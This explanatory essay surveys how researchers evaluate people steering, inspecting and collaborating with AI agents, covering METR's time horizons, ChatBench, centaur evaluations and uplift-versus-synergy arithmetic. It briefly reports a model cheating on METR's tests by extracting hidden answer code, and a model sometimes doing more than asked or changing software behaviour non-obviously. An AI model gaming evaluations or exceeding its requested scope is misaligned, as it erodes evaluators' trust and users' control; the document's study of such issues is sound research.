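# How people steer, check and work with AI systems, studied apart from benchmark scores

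## What steering, inspection and collaboration mean, and how AI systems are usually scored

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a set of tasks to do alone and counting how many results are right. A smaller body of research measures how well people can direct a system and find out whether its work is correct, and whether they get more done with it than without it. Some researchers now propose making this a research target separate from benchmark scores.

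Suppose an analyst at a retail chain asks a coding agent for a report on refunds by region over the last two years. An *agent* is an AI system that takes many actions in a row, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task. It works inside a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context and passes messages to and from the user. The analyst has asked the agent to date each refund by when the money was returned. Ten minutes into the job, the finance department tells her that it uses the date of the original purchase, so she tells the agent to switch. Half an hour later she has twelve charts and a headline figure (refunds up 8%), and she has to decide whether to send them to her director.

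*Steering* is everything the analyst does to direct the agent. It includes her first request, the change she makes halfway through, and the permissions she sets. For example, she might let the agent read the customer table but not write to it. *Steerability* is how far the system's behaviour changes as she directs, without unwanted changes elsewhere. An agent would do badly on this if it moved ten charts to purchase dates but left two on the old dates, or if it moved all twelve but also dropped every store with incomplete purchase records.

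*Inspection* is finding out what the agent did and whether it is right. The analyst can look at the output, the agent's explanation of it, or the *trace*, the record of messages, actions and tool results. A chart built on the wrong dates looks much like a correct one, so her safest check is probably to find the database query in the trace and recompute a month by hand. If checking takes as long as writing the report herself, the agent has saved her no time.

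*Interactivity* is a system's ability to take in and respond to a person's input while work or conversation is under way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026), an AI company's announcement of models built for real-time use, says that a model usually receives no input while the user is still typing, and takes in nothing new while it generates unless someone interrupts it. An agent's work consists of many short generations, so a harness can insert the analyst's message between two of them. If the harness instead holds the message until the job is over, she gets a finished report on the wrong dates and has to start again.

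*Collaboration* is all the work the person and the agent do together, including the agent's own contributions, such as asking which date the person means. Researchers score *collaboration quality*, how well the system behaves towards the person, separately from whether the task succeeds. An agent might ignore three of the person's messages and still produce a correct report. It might also produce a wrong report after clearly flagging the assumption that caused the error.

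### Tests with no person in them

A *static benchmark* gives a system a fixed set of tasks to complete alone and scores the results. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years the standard example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The tester gives the model each question with its answer options, often restricts the reply to a single letter, and compares the reply with the answer key. The test is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it, which helps explain why developers reported MMLU scores for many models.

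Such a test leaves out nearly everything in the analyst's case. The question is already complete, so nobody phrases it badly or changes it halfway, and nobody has to decide whether to believe the answer. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, added people to the test by having online participants answer MMLU questions in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. The gap fell to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 when participants tried each question themselves before using the model.

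Some of the mismatch came from the test format. When the models answered with a single letter, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer in free text, the difference fell to 10 points. Testers can therefore reduce the mismatch without recruiting anyone. Both models are now old, and the differences may not be the same size for current ones.

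Autonomous agent benchmarks come closer to the analyst's job. The tester puts an agent in a working environment with files and tools, gives it an instruction and a limit on time or computation, and lets it run. A program then checks the result, for example against hidden tests. The agent has to find its way around the data and recover from its own errors, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't require. But the instruction is still complete at the start, and nobody interrupts. Nobody has to inspect the work either, because the hidden tests contain a right answer, which the analyst doesn't have.

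### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI does alone comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the reporter judged that no other piece of AI data had caught the public's attention like METR's chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind the chart, the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it runs for two hours.

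METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its successes. One way to write such a curve is

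P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. Take h = 2 hours and β = 1 for easy arithmetic. The predicted success rate is then 80% on a thirty-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour one, so the agent with a "two-hour" horizon is only good for half an hour if the user wants it to succeed four times in five.

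Agents' success rates vary more between tasks of similar length than the curve suggests. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

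Then the models began to exceed the range METR could measure reliably. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little remained to set an upper bound on the estimate. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

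OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem in June. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported that the model's result depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On its standard harness, METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any earlier public model.

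METR's November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

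METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from most jobs. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to an employee who knows the code. METR's follow-up work also found that agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's list of differences, including that agents are rarely penalized for mistakes, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because the horizon does track the difficulty of the well-specified tasks an agent can finish, but it doesn't measure whether the analyst could redirect the agent or catch its error.

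A rough comparison shows how much the setting matters. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, that its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On the simple curve above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 84% of three-hour tasks. The exact gap between 46% and 84% means little, because the tasks are different and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving systems.

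### Earlier research on people and computers working together

The idea of designing the partnership between people and computers is much older than language models. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) predicted a "very close coupling" of the two at a time when using a computer meant handing in a job and waiting. The paper imagines a commander directing a battle on that schedule, who would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for the computer to spend 47 seconds calculating the answer.

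Licklider wanted computers to help formulate problems, and he wanted people and computers to make decisions together without depending rigidly on a program written in advance. People would set the goals, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations. The analyst does all three. She also discovers halfway through what her question really was, and Licklider thought the computers of his day supported that part of the work worst.

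In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research addressed the narrower question of when software should act without waiting for a command. He treated this as a decision under uncertainty, in which the software estimates how likely it is that the user has a certain goal, then weighs the expected benefit of acting against the harm of acting wrongly. It can also ask the user. For the refund report, answering a question about dates would take the analyst a few seconds, while a wrong guess would waste her afternoon, so the agent should ask.

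Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019) gathered such advice into guidelines for designers, grouped by whether they apply at first use, during use, when the system is wrong, or over time. One guideline is to make it easy for users to correct the system when it is wrong. A design team can check a product against the list, but a product that passes may still leave its users no better off.

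HALIE, a framework for evaluating interaction between people and language models, scores the interaction itself. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Mina Lee and colleagues (2022) used it to study social dialogue, question answering, crossword puzzles, text summarisation and metaphor generation, and recorded a trace of each session. According to the survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), HALIE added to ordinary scoring measures of the process (such as the edits a user makes), the judgement of the people who used the model, and criteria of preference (such as enjoyment). Lee and colleagues found that a model that scored better on its own did not always serve people better. Their question-answering study used only 30 MMLU questions, and Chang and colleagues later used 396 to address this limit.

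### What a study has to settle

Testing the analyst together with her agent requires several decisions that a benchmark designer never faces, including what to compare their joint result with. The *uplift* is her result with the agent minus her result alone, while the *synergy* is her result with the agent minus the better of the two working alone. A study can find uplift without synergy.

These studies also need participants. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 online workers for their main study and paid them $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. In pilots, college mathematics was too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the model's first answer with little discussion. An analyst who knows what refunds normally look like would behave differently but is harder to recruit. Some researchers replace the person with a *user simulator*, a script or model that plays the user's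 part.

People can judge the same model differently depending on the interface. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a developer's report that some people who worked with a model live found it too slow and got less value from it, while long autonomous runs better showed its coding ability. The 9-point and 5-point gaps in *ChatBench* suggest that the order of steps also matters. For the refund report, a researcher would have to decide whether the analyst can interrupt the agent, and whether she sees the trace or only the charts.

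Last, the researcher has to choose which behaviour to score. If the only measure is whether the final report is correct, an analyst who sends a correct report unread gets full marks. To test whether she can inspect the work, the researcher could plant a wrong date in some reports and none in others, then count how often she accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. Researchers call doing both *appropriate reliance*. Her time, the number of corrections she makes and whether the agent follows them are separate measurements. The researcher has to plan for them before the first session, because they can't be recovered afterwards if the harness keeps no trace.

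## Why collaboration is proposed as a research target of its own, and what is said against it

Grading the analyst's finished report takes far less work than finding out how she steered the agent, whether she checked its work, and what she would have managed without it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued that machine learning researchers should do this extra work more often. They proposed *centaur evaluations*, tests that score a person and an AI system on a task they do together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want the whole field to focus on teams of people and AI systems.

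Both works are position papers, which argue for a change and don't report new experiments. An AI company and a group of researchers who study harms from AI have made related arguments. Together, these sources give four reasons to study collaboration separately, concerning knowledge, incentives, skills and harm.

### Knowledge that people can't hand over in advance

Thinking Machines Lab argued in May 2026 that in most real work, people can't fully specify what they want and then walk away. The analyst couldn't, because she heard about the finance department's rule ten minutes into the job. The company added that people are dropping out of the work, even where they are still needed, because the interface gives them no way to take part.

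Two months later, Thinking Machines gave a deeper reason in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge (what people know how to do but can't fully put into words) and the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 work on knowledge scattered among the people who use it. For example, a shopkeeper who rearranges the shelves knows things that an outsider can't see, that change with every week's sales, and that differ from one shop to the next. On this view, central planners failed because they couldn't collect such knowledge, however intelligent they were, and a single central AI would have the same trouble collecting it.

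The argument is that work depends on tacit, local and changing knowledge, which the people who have it can't hand over before the work starts. The AI therefore has to learn it while working with them, so a system that collaborates well with people will produce better work.

The description of the shopkeeper is hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it, because a system can acquire local knowledge without talking to anyone. An agent with access to the retail chain's files might find the finance department's rule in last year's report. It could also deliver a draft, let the analyst object, and start again, which is acceptable if each run takes little of her time.

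Hayek's argument also supports training models to work without live collaboration. Thinking Machines uses it largely to argue that organisations should own their models and train them on their own knowledge, and a model trained on the shopkeeper's decisions might then manage the shelves alone. The essay's Toyota example is ambiguous in the same way. In 2014 the company brought expert craftsmen back onto a largely automated line, and Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, said people needed the knowledge and skills "to teach the machine". Toyota evidently needed its craftsmen to improve the automation, but whether it still needs them once the machine has learned depends on how often the craft changes.

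The argument is strongest where requirements keep changing, because a record of past decisions soon goes out of date. The company offers no measurement of how much work has requirements that change this way.

### How benchmarks direct research

The argument about incentives has more steps:

1. Researchers improve what benchmarks measure.
2. Most benchmarks measure an AI system working alone, often against a person working alone.
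3. Systems improved in this way get better at replacing people than at helping them.
4. Replacing people does workers and society more harm than helping them does.

Proponents conclude that researchers should score people and AI together. Kulveit and colleagues call the current practice the "Replacement Paradigm". On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page for the project, *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt says that by measuring models on human tasks "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily".

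Benchmarks influence research, but developers also listen to paying customers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models. It automatically classified 52% of tasks as augmenting a person's work, up from 47% in 2025, even though most benchmarks scored the models alone. These figures don't show whether the models were good helpers.

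*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the system that performs best alone is also the best helper, using seven real-world tasks. In one condition a model did the task itself, and in the other it wrote guidance for a weaker "worker" model, which then did the task. A panel of language models judged the results in blind pairwise comparisons. The models' rankings in the two conditions were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the best model at doing the work was not the best helper. On three tasks the worker did best with no guidance.

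This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but it involved no people. The worker received a single text and couldn't ask about it, whereas the analyst can question or ignore bad advice. In *ChatBench*, which used real people, GPT-4o kept its lead, but the lead was much smaller. Solo scores may often identify the better model but exaggerate its advantage. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and others, which showed that the most accurate system can be a worse partner because people struggle to predict a highly complex model.

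Testing agents alone can serve goals other than replacing workers. *JobBench* (2026) scores agents alone on 130 tasks from 35 occupations, but the tasks are ones that workers had said they wanted to delegate. The best of 36 models, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness, scored 45.9%, and no model outside the Claude and GPT families passed 20%. Researchers can use such a benchmark to direct development towards what workers want without recruiting new participants for every model, but it doesn't measure whether a worker could correct the agent halfway through a task.

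Economists disagree about the harm from replacing people. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) worries that machines that replicate human abilities become better substitutes for workers, who then lose economic and political bargaining power. He accepts that automation raises productivity and often takes over dangerous or dull tasks first. He writes that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but that the people who depended on that sharing would be in a weak position to insist on it.

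Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, answered that automating a task can improve many people's job prospects. Their argument rests on the skill premium, the extra pay that a scarce skill commands. When AI takes over the task that needed the scarce skill, they argue, more people can do the rest of the job. Suppose an agent can write the retail chain's database queries. A store manager who understands refunds but has never written a query can now produce the report. The agent helps the manager but substitutes for the analyst, who may lose the premium she earned for knowing how to write queries. Benchmark scores don't measure which effect is larger across an economy.

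The argument about incentives therefore depends on an unsettled question in economics. A simpler reason to test people and AI systems together, which holds whatever the answer, is that finding out whether people get more done with a system requires letting them use it.

### Skills that need a partner

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their emphasis from Haupt and Brynjolfsson's, who want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. They also expect team evaluations to produce systems with better social abilities. They list several that mainstream benchmarks rarely reward:

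- giving explanations that a person working on the same task can use
- asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty
- adapting to a partner's expertise and goals
- helping the partner learn

These abilities matter when a model works with a person, but a static benchmark tests the model alone. A developer who trains for benchmark scores gains nothing by improving these abilities and may weaken them. On a four-option question, for example, a model that guesses at random scores a quarter of a mark on average, while a model that admits it doesn't know scores zero.

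But a tester can correct that without recruiting anyone, by deducting a mark for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected mark is then

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and answering pays only when p is above one half. Part of the argument is really a complaint about scoring rules. Clarifying questions are harder to fix this way, because somebody (or a user simulator) has to answer them. Explanations need a reader too, since the test of an explanation is whether the analyst can use it to find the wrong dates.

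A benchmark of a model's own output also can't show what role the model should play. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2024 study of creative work in which Chen and Chan compared using a model as a ghostwriter with using it to give feedback on people's own drafts. The feedback brought non-experts closer to expert quality. Experts did worse with the ghostwriter because its text anchored their thinking.

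Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains some informal evidence about recent models. Staff commonly described the model as a thinking partner that volunteered alternative ideas, and it sometimes caught things they had missed. It also wrote densely, as if the reader shared its context, and left notes in code that referred to details a reader wouldn't have. So it had some of the skills that Kulveit and colleagues want but was poor at explaining itself to a newcomer. Staff found that prompting could change the writing style. Anthropic drew some of these observations from the model's own summary of internal discussions about it, and asks readers to treat them as illustrations.

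### Harms that build up over many conversations

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) focus more on safety than on productivity. They imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the standard safety tests, yet the conversations gradually shape the student's decisions and make the student emotionally dependent. Testing one reply at a time will not detect harm that comes from the whole series of conversations.

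Slightly biased advice might have little effect once but change how a manager hires after many conversations. Warm replies could lead to an unhealthy attachment if they continue for months. Some behaviour appears only after a few turns, as one experiment found with models that claimed human-like desires.

Ibrahim and colleagues make two further criticisms of static tests. Testers write prompts as if all users were alike, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models may adapt to these differences. Testers also usually examine the text of a reply but not its effect, so they can find manipulative language without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision.

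These points need different kinds of test. Testers need longer conversations to catch behaviour that appears on the fifth turn, and a simulated user can supply them. Researchers must study people over time to find out whether they become dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a project that analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and repeatedly surveyed users. Once experiments have linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on people, testers can look for the pattern with a static test that takes few resources.

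The student is hypothetical, and the paper gives no estimate of how common such harm is. Researchers also can't ethically make people dependent to measure dependence, so the paper suggests simulations to study young users or emotional attachment. But the paper's central claim is that a test of single replies can't detect a slow change in a person, which is close to true by definition. Safety researchers already include the person when they test for one kind of harm. Kulveit and colleagues note that a test of whether a model helps someone design a bioweapon is in effect a test of a human–AI team.

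This is an argument for studying people, but it complicates the goal of building better AI partners. A companion trained to please the student could make the student both more satisfied and more dependent.

### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

One defence against that problem is to measure more than satisfaction. Kulveit and colleagues propose 13 metrics in three groups, shown below with examples from the refund report.

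| Group | Metrics | What a researcher might ask about the refund report |
|---|---|---|
| Team task performance | Outcome quality, efficiency, robustness, innovation | Are the twelve charts right, and how long did they take? |
| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration, agency | Does the analyst accept the agent's work only when it is right? Can she still write a query herself? |
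| Collaborative fluency | Interaction efficiency, shared awareness, adaptability, error resilience | How many messages did the change of dates take? Did the agent recover from misunderstandings? |

*Trust calibration* in their list is what other researchers call appropriate reliance, and *agency* is the person's sense of control. A companion that made the student dependent should score badly on agency even if it scored well on satisfaction. The group doesn't set fixed weights, because the right ones depend on the type of work. For live work such as pair programming, they would prioritize turn-taking and flow. When an AI drafts a document for a person to edit later, the quality gained and the ease of revision matter more. If the AI recommends and the person decides, researchers should look at how good the person's overrides are. If the AI decides and the person supervises, they should look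 at how many errors the person catches and how long the person can stay attentive.

They would also keep the existing benchmarks. A self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own, they write, even though it shares the road with human drivers and has operators watching over it. They suggest three tiers of evaluation:

1. *Standalone benchmarks* to screen for basic capability. These are fast and cheap.
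2. *Surrogates for team evaluation*, such as simulated users, to try out designs for collaboration at moderate cost.
3. *Tests with real participants* for systems close to deployment, or to establish how well teams perform in a new field. These are slow and expensive, but the authors consider them necessary for full validity.

### Cost, variation and whether this is already a field

The tiers are mainly a reply to the objection about cost. Researchers who work with people need ethics approval and have to recruit and pay participants, while a static benchmark can run overnight. The main *ChatBench* study paid 650 people a total of $3,250 in base payments. Hiring 650 analysts for three hours each at an assumed $50 an hour would cost $97,500, and the researchers might have to repeat the study for the next model. The developer might well replace the tested model before they publish.

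Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit through crowdsourcing. They cite LMArena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. LMArena shows that many people will take part, but voting for the nicer answer is much less work than spending an afternoon on a report, and the vote doesn't reveal whether the voter got anything done. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend simulated users, but warn that these probably understate people's biases, tiredness, emotions and differences from one another. This is a workable compromise on cost, as long as nobody treats a second-tier score as a substitute for the third tier.

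Variation between people also makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Researchers can reduce the noise by having each participant work under several conditions and comparing that person's results across them. Differences in how skilled people already are at working with AI matter especially. If one group of analysts has used agents daily for a year and another hasn't, a gap between their results may have little to do with the systems they tested. Kulveit and colleagues suggest learning to measure this skill as a good place to start.

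Other critics say the subject already exists as human–computer interaction (HCI). Work by Horvitz and by Mina Lee and colleagues supports this view, and HCI researchers have validated ways of measuring trust and mental effort. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these methods need surveys, trained observers, or participants who think aloud, which isn't practical for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. They would like to use signals from the logs instead, and eventually to train models on them.

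That reply is a substantial concession, because the methods for a single careful study are available now. HCI hasn't supplied a measure that takes little effort to use and stays valid once developers start optimising for it. Suppose a leaderboard counted how often people overrule the agent. A low count could mean that the agent was usually right or that its users had stopped checking its work. Researchers would have to find out which before anyone trained a model to lower the count. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this problem is unsolved, but they expect good team benchmarks to create an incentive to solve it.

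### The chess objection

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov introduced centaur chess, in which a person works with a computer during play. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), a paper on military simulation, reports that he also noticed the person's role changing as programs grew stronger. Today's strongest engines learn purely by playing against themselves. If other work changes as chess did, tests of collaboration will measure a temporary stage in which systems still have weaknesses that people can fix.

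Kulveit and colleagues answer six objections in their paper, but not this one. Thinking Machines does address it. The company concedes the point for chess and adds mathematics, where models now solve long-standing problems on their own. It argues that both fields are unusual because their goals are fixed and easy to state, such as winning the game or proving the theorem, and because they contain no hidden knowledge, since the rules are universal and both chess players can see the whole board.

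The refund report differs from chess on both counts, because the analyst's goal changed during the job and only the finance department knew the rule that changed it. The chain could write that rule into a file for the next agent, which would make this job a little more like chess. Software falls between the two, because automated tests can specify part of the goal but rarely all of it. The company's distinction helps to separate the two kinds of work, though work can move from one kind to the other as organisations write more down.

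There is some evidence that people could still improve on AI systems' results in some kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Woelfle and others, in which people and AI systems assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence. Together they were right 89–96% of the time, more often than either alone. The study used models available in 2024, and people may add less to the results of newer ones.

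The objection also weakens the argument about incentives, because a centaur evaluation that scores only the joint result can reward replacement just as a solo benchmark does. Imagine that the analyst alone would score 40 out of 100, the agent alone 95, and the two together 93, because she occasionally overrules a correct result. Her uplift is 53 points, but the synergy is −2. If only the joint score counts, the winning system will be the one that persuades her to accept everything. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal partly guards against this, because researchers would also report how each performs alone and use a "centaur production function" to show how much each extra minute of human time adds.

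The objection has less force against the study of steering and inspection. Even if the analyst can't improve any of the charts, she has to say what the report is for and answer for it to her director. To do both, she must be able to redirect the agent and find out what it did. But this is an argument for control, and its supporters should present it that way, without promising that people will always raise the score.

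### Evidence for leaving the system alone

Thinking Machines Lab quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes people who found the model too slow to work with live. The system card is awkward for the company's case for collaboration, because Anthropic's early testers said they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours for the first time. One piece of advice was to describe the task and how to verify progress, then come back later.

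Anthropic also describes drawbacks to working this way. The model's mistakes could be subtler and take longer to verify. It occasionally did more than anyone had asked, or changed how existing software behaved in non-obvious ways. Several engineers said the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to check its work and steer agents. The company's reliability engineers couldn't leave it to fix problems in live systems alone, because it frequently mistook correlation for causation. The same few pages contain evidence for both longer autonomous runs and more research on inspection.

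Anthropic's observations don't show why live work went less well, because they come mostly from its own staff and include no figures comparing live with autonomous use. People may have had little to add, or they may have had plenty to add but given up waiting for the model. Thinking Machines Lab favours the second kind of explanation and is building models that respond in real time.

Kulveit and colleagues sketch an experiment in which participants would fix real problems from open-source software projects. The researchers would compare a person alone, an AI system alone, a person working live with the system, and a person who hands over the work and returns to it later. They would measure how many problems were solved in each condition, how good the code was, how long it took, and whether people accepted good suggestions and overruled bad ones. Participants would also solve separate problems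 without help before and after, to show whether they had learned anything. To find out whether slowness was the trouble, researchers would also have to vary the system's response time.

The companies in this dispute have money at stake. Thinking Machines offers tools for customising models, and says in its essay that it benefits when customers draw on their own knowledge. Companies that sell autonomous agents have the opposite interest. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran thousands of agents continuously for a week. The agents made the vast majority of the changes to an experimental web browser, with almost no human intervention. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code, so the run is better evidence of how long agents can keep working than of whether anyone could rely on what they built. Academics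 have a smaller stake, as Haupt's group at Stanford is preparing centaur evaluations.

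## Choosing the comparison: person alone, AI alone, or both together

Suppose a researcher gives the analyst 100 refund records and asks her to decide whether each one belongs in the report. She gets 70 right on her own, the agent gets 80 on its own, and the two together get 76. Whether 76 is a good result depends on the baseline, the score the researcher compares it with.

Write H for the person's score alone, A for the AI system's score alone, and T for their score together. Then

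uplift = T − H = 76 − 70 = +6

synergy = T − max(H, A) = 76 − 80 = −4

So the analyst does better with the agent than alone, but the agent alone does better still. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call uplift "human augmentation". They consider it useful where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the retail chain must have a person decide, the agent's solo score is irrelevant and +6 is the relevant figure. If the chain can let the agent decide, involving the analyst means four fewer correct records in every hundred, and the chain also pays for her time.

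Synergy is also harder to measure fairly, because the formula uses the higher of two noisy scores. If the person and the system both have a true score of 70, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the higher of the two measured scores will average about 72. If their true score working together is also 70, they will seem to have a synergy of about −2. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate set of questions to decide which baseline is stronger.

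### Where a pair gains and loses points

The three totals don't show what went wrong between the analyst and the agent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. The 100 refund records might divide like this:

| Who was right alone | Records | Right together |
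|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 |
| Only the analyst | 12 | 6 |
| Only the agent | 22 | 12 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

Compared with the agent alone, the pair gained 6 records where the analyst corrected the agent and lost 10 where she overruled a right answer, a net loss of 4. Compared with the analyst alone, the pair gained 12 and lost 6, a net gain of 6. If she had always known whether to trust her own answer or the agent's, the pair would have reached 92. Synergy here required her to correct more errors than she introduced. She accepted 12 of the agent's 22 good answers, and accepting 17 would have been enough.

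To fill in such a table, a researcher needs the analyst's own answer to each question before the analyst sees the agent's. Answering first changes the session, and in *ChatBench* it changed the results.

A very strong agent leaves little room for synergy. If it gets 95 of 100 records right alone, as in the earlier example, the analyst can correct five at most, and wrongly overruling the agent a few times would cancel the gain. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage also made people correct the AI less. Synergy could still occur despite automation bias (people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends), as long as the people and the AI made mistakes on different cases.

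### Minutes and tokens

All three scores depend on how much time and computing the researcher allows. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expresses this in its centaur production function:

Y = f(K, L)

Performance on the task is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget (for example in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and L is minutes of human time. The person alone is f(0, L), the system alone is f(K, 0), and the two together are f(K, L). Each model has its own f.

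It is easy to calculate uplift from two scores without checking that the time limits were the same. If the analyst had an hour to score 70 alone but only 20 minutes to score 76 with the agent, the uplift of 6 doesn't account for the 40 minutes she saved. A researcher who wants to measure the uplift in accuracy should also test her alone for 20 minutes.

The function also gives the marginal value of a minute, which is how much the score changes when the person spends one more minute on the task. A researcher can estimate it from two operating points with the same computing budget, by dividing the change in score by the change in minutes. If the pair scores 76 with 20 minutes of the analyst's time and 79 with 30, each extra minute is worth

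(79 − 76) / (30 − 20) = 0.3 points

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, those ten minutes cost $8.33, or $2.78 for each additional correct record. Here are some more invented points for the same pair:

| Minutes of the analyst's time | Score | Change per extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (agent alone) | 80 | |
| 20 | 76 | −0.2 |
| 30 | 79 | +0.3 |
| 60 | 82 | +0.1 |

In this example, the synergy is −4 at 20 minutes and +2 at an hour, because a hurried check does harm and a careful one helps. A study with a single time limit would find only one of these results. The researcher also has to hold K fixed, because an agent that runs longer while the analyst thinks may improve without her help. There are still few real curves of this kind.

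### What experiments on earlier systems found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

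People generally did better with AI than alone, with an average uplift of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). However, people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average synergy of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Synergy was higher when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (averaging +0.19), than when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). The average for creative work rests on only 34 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it doesn't establish that people and AI achieve synergy on such work.

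Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. Synergy averaged +0.46 when people outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One research team in the sample used the same procedure on three tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it. The AI helped people more on the hotel reviews (14 points against 9), but the combined score there was 4 points below the AI's own. On the birds, it was 9 points above what people scored alone, which was the better of the two solo scores. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. However, a strong AI also sets a higher score for the pair to beat, which would produce some of the same pattern by itself.

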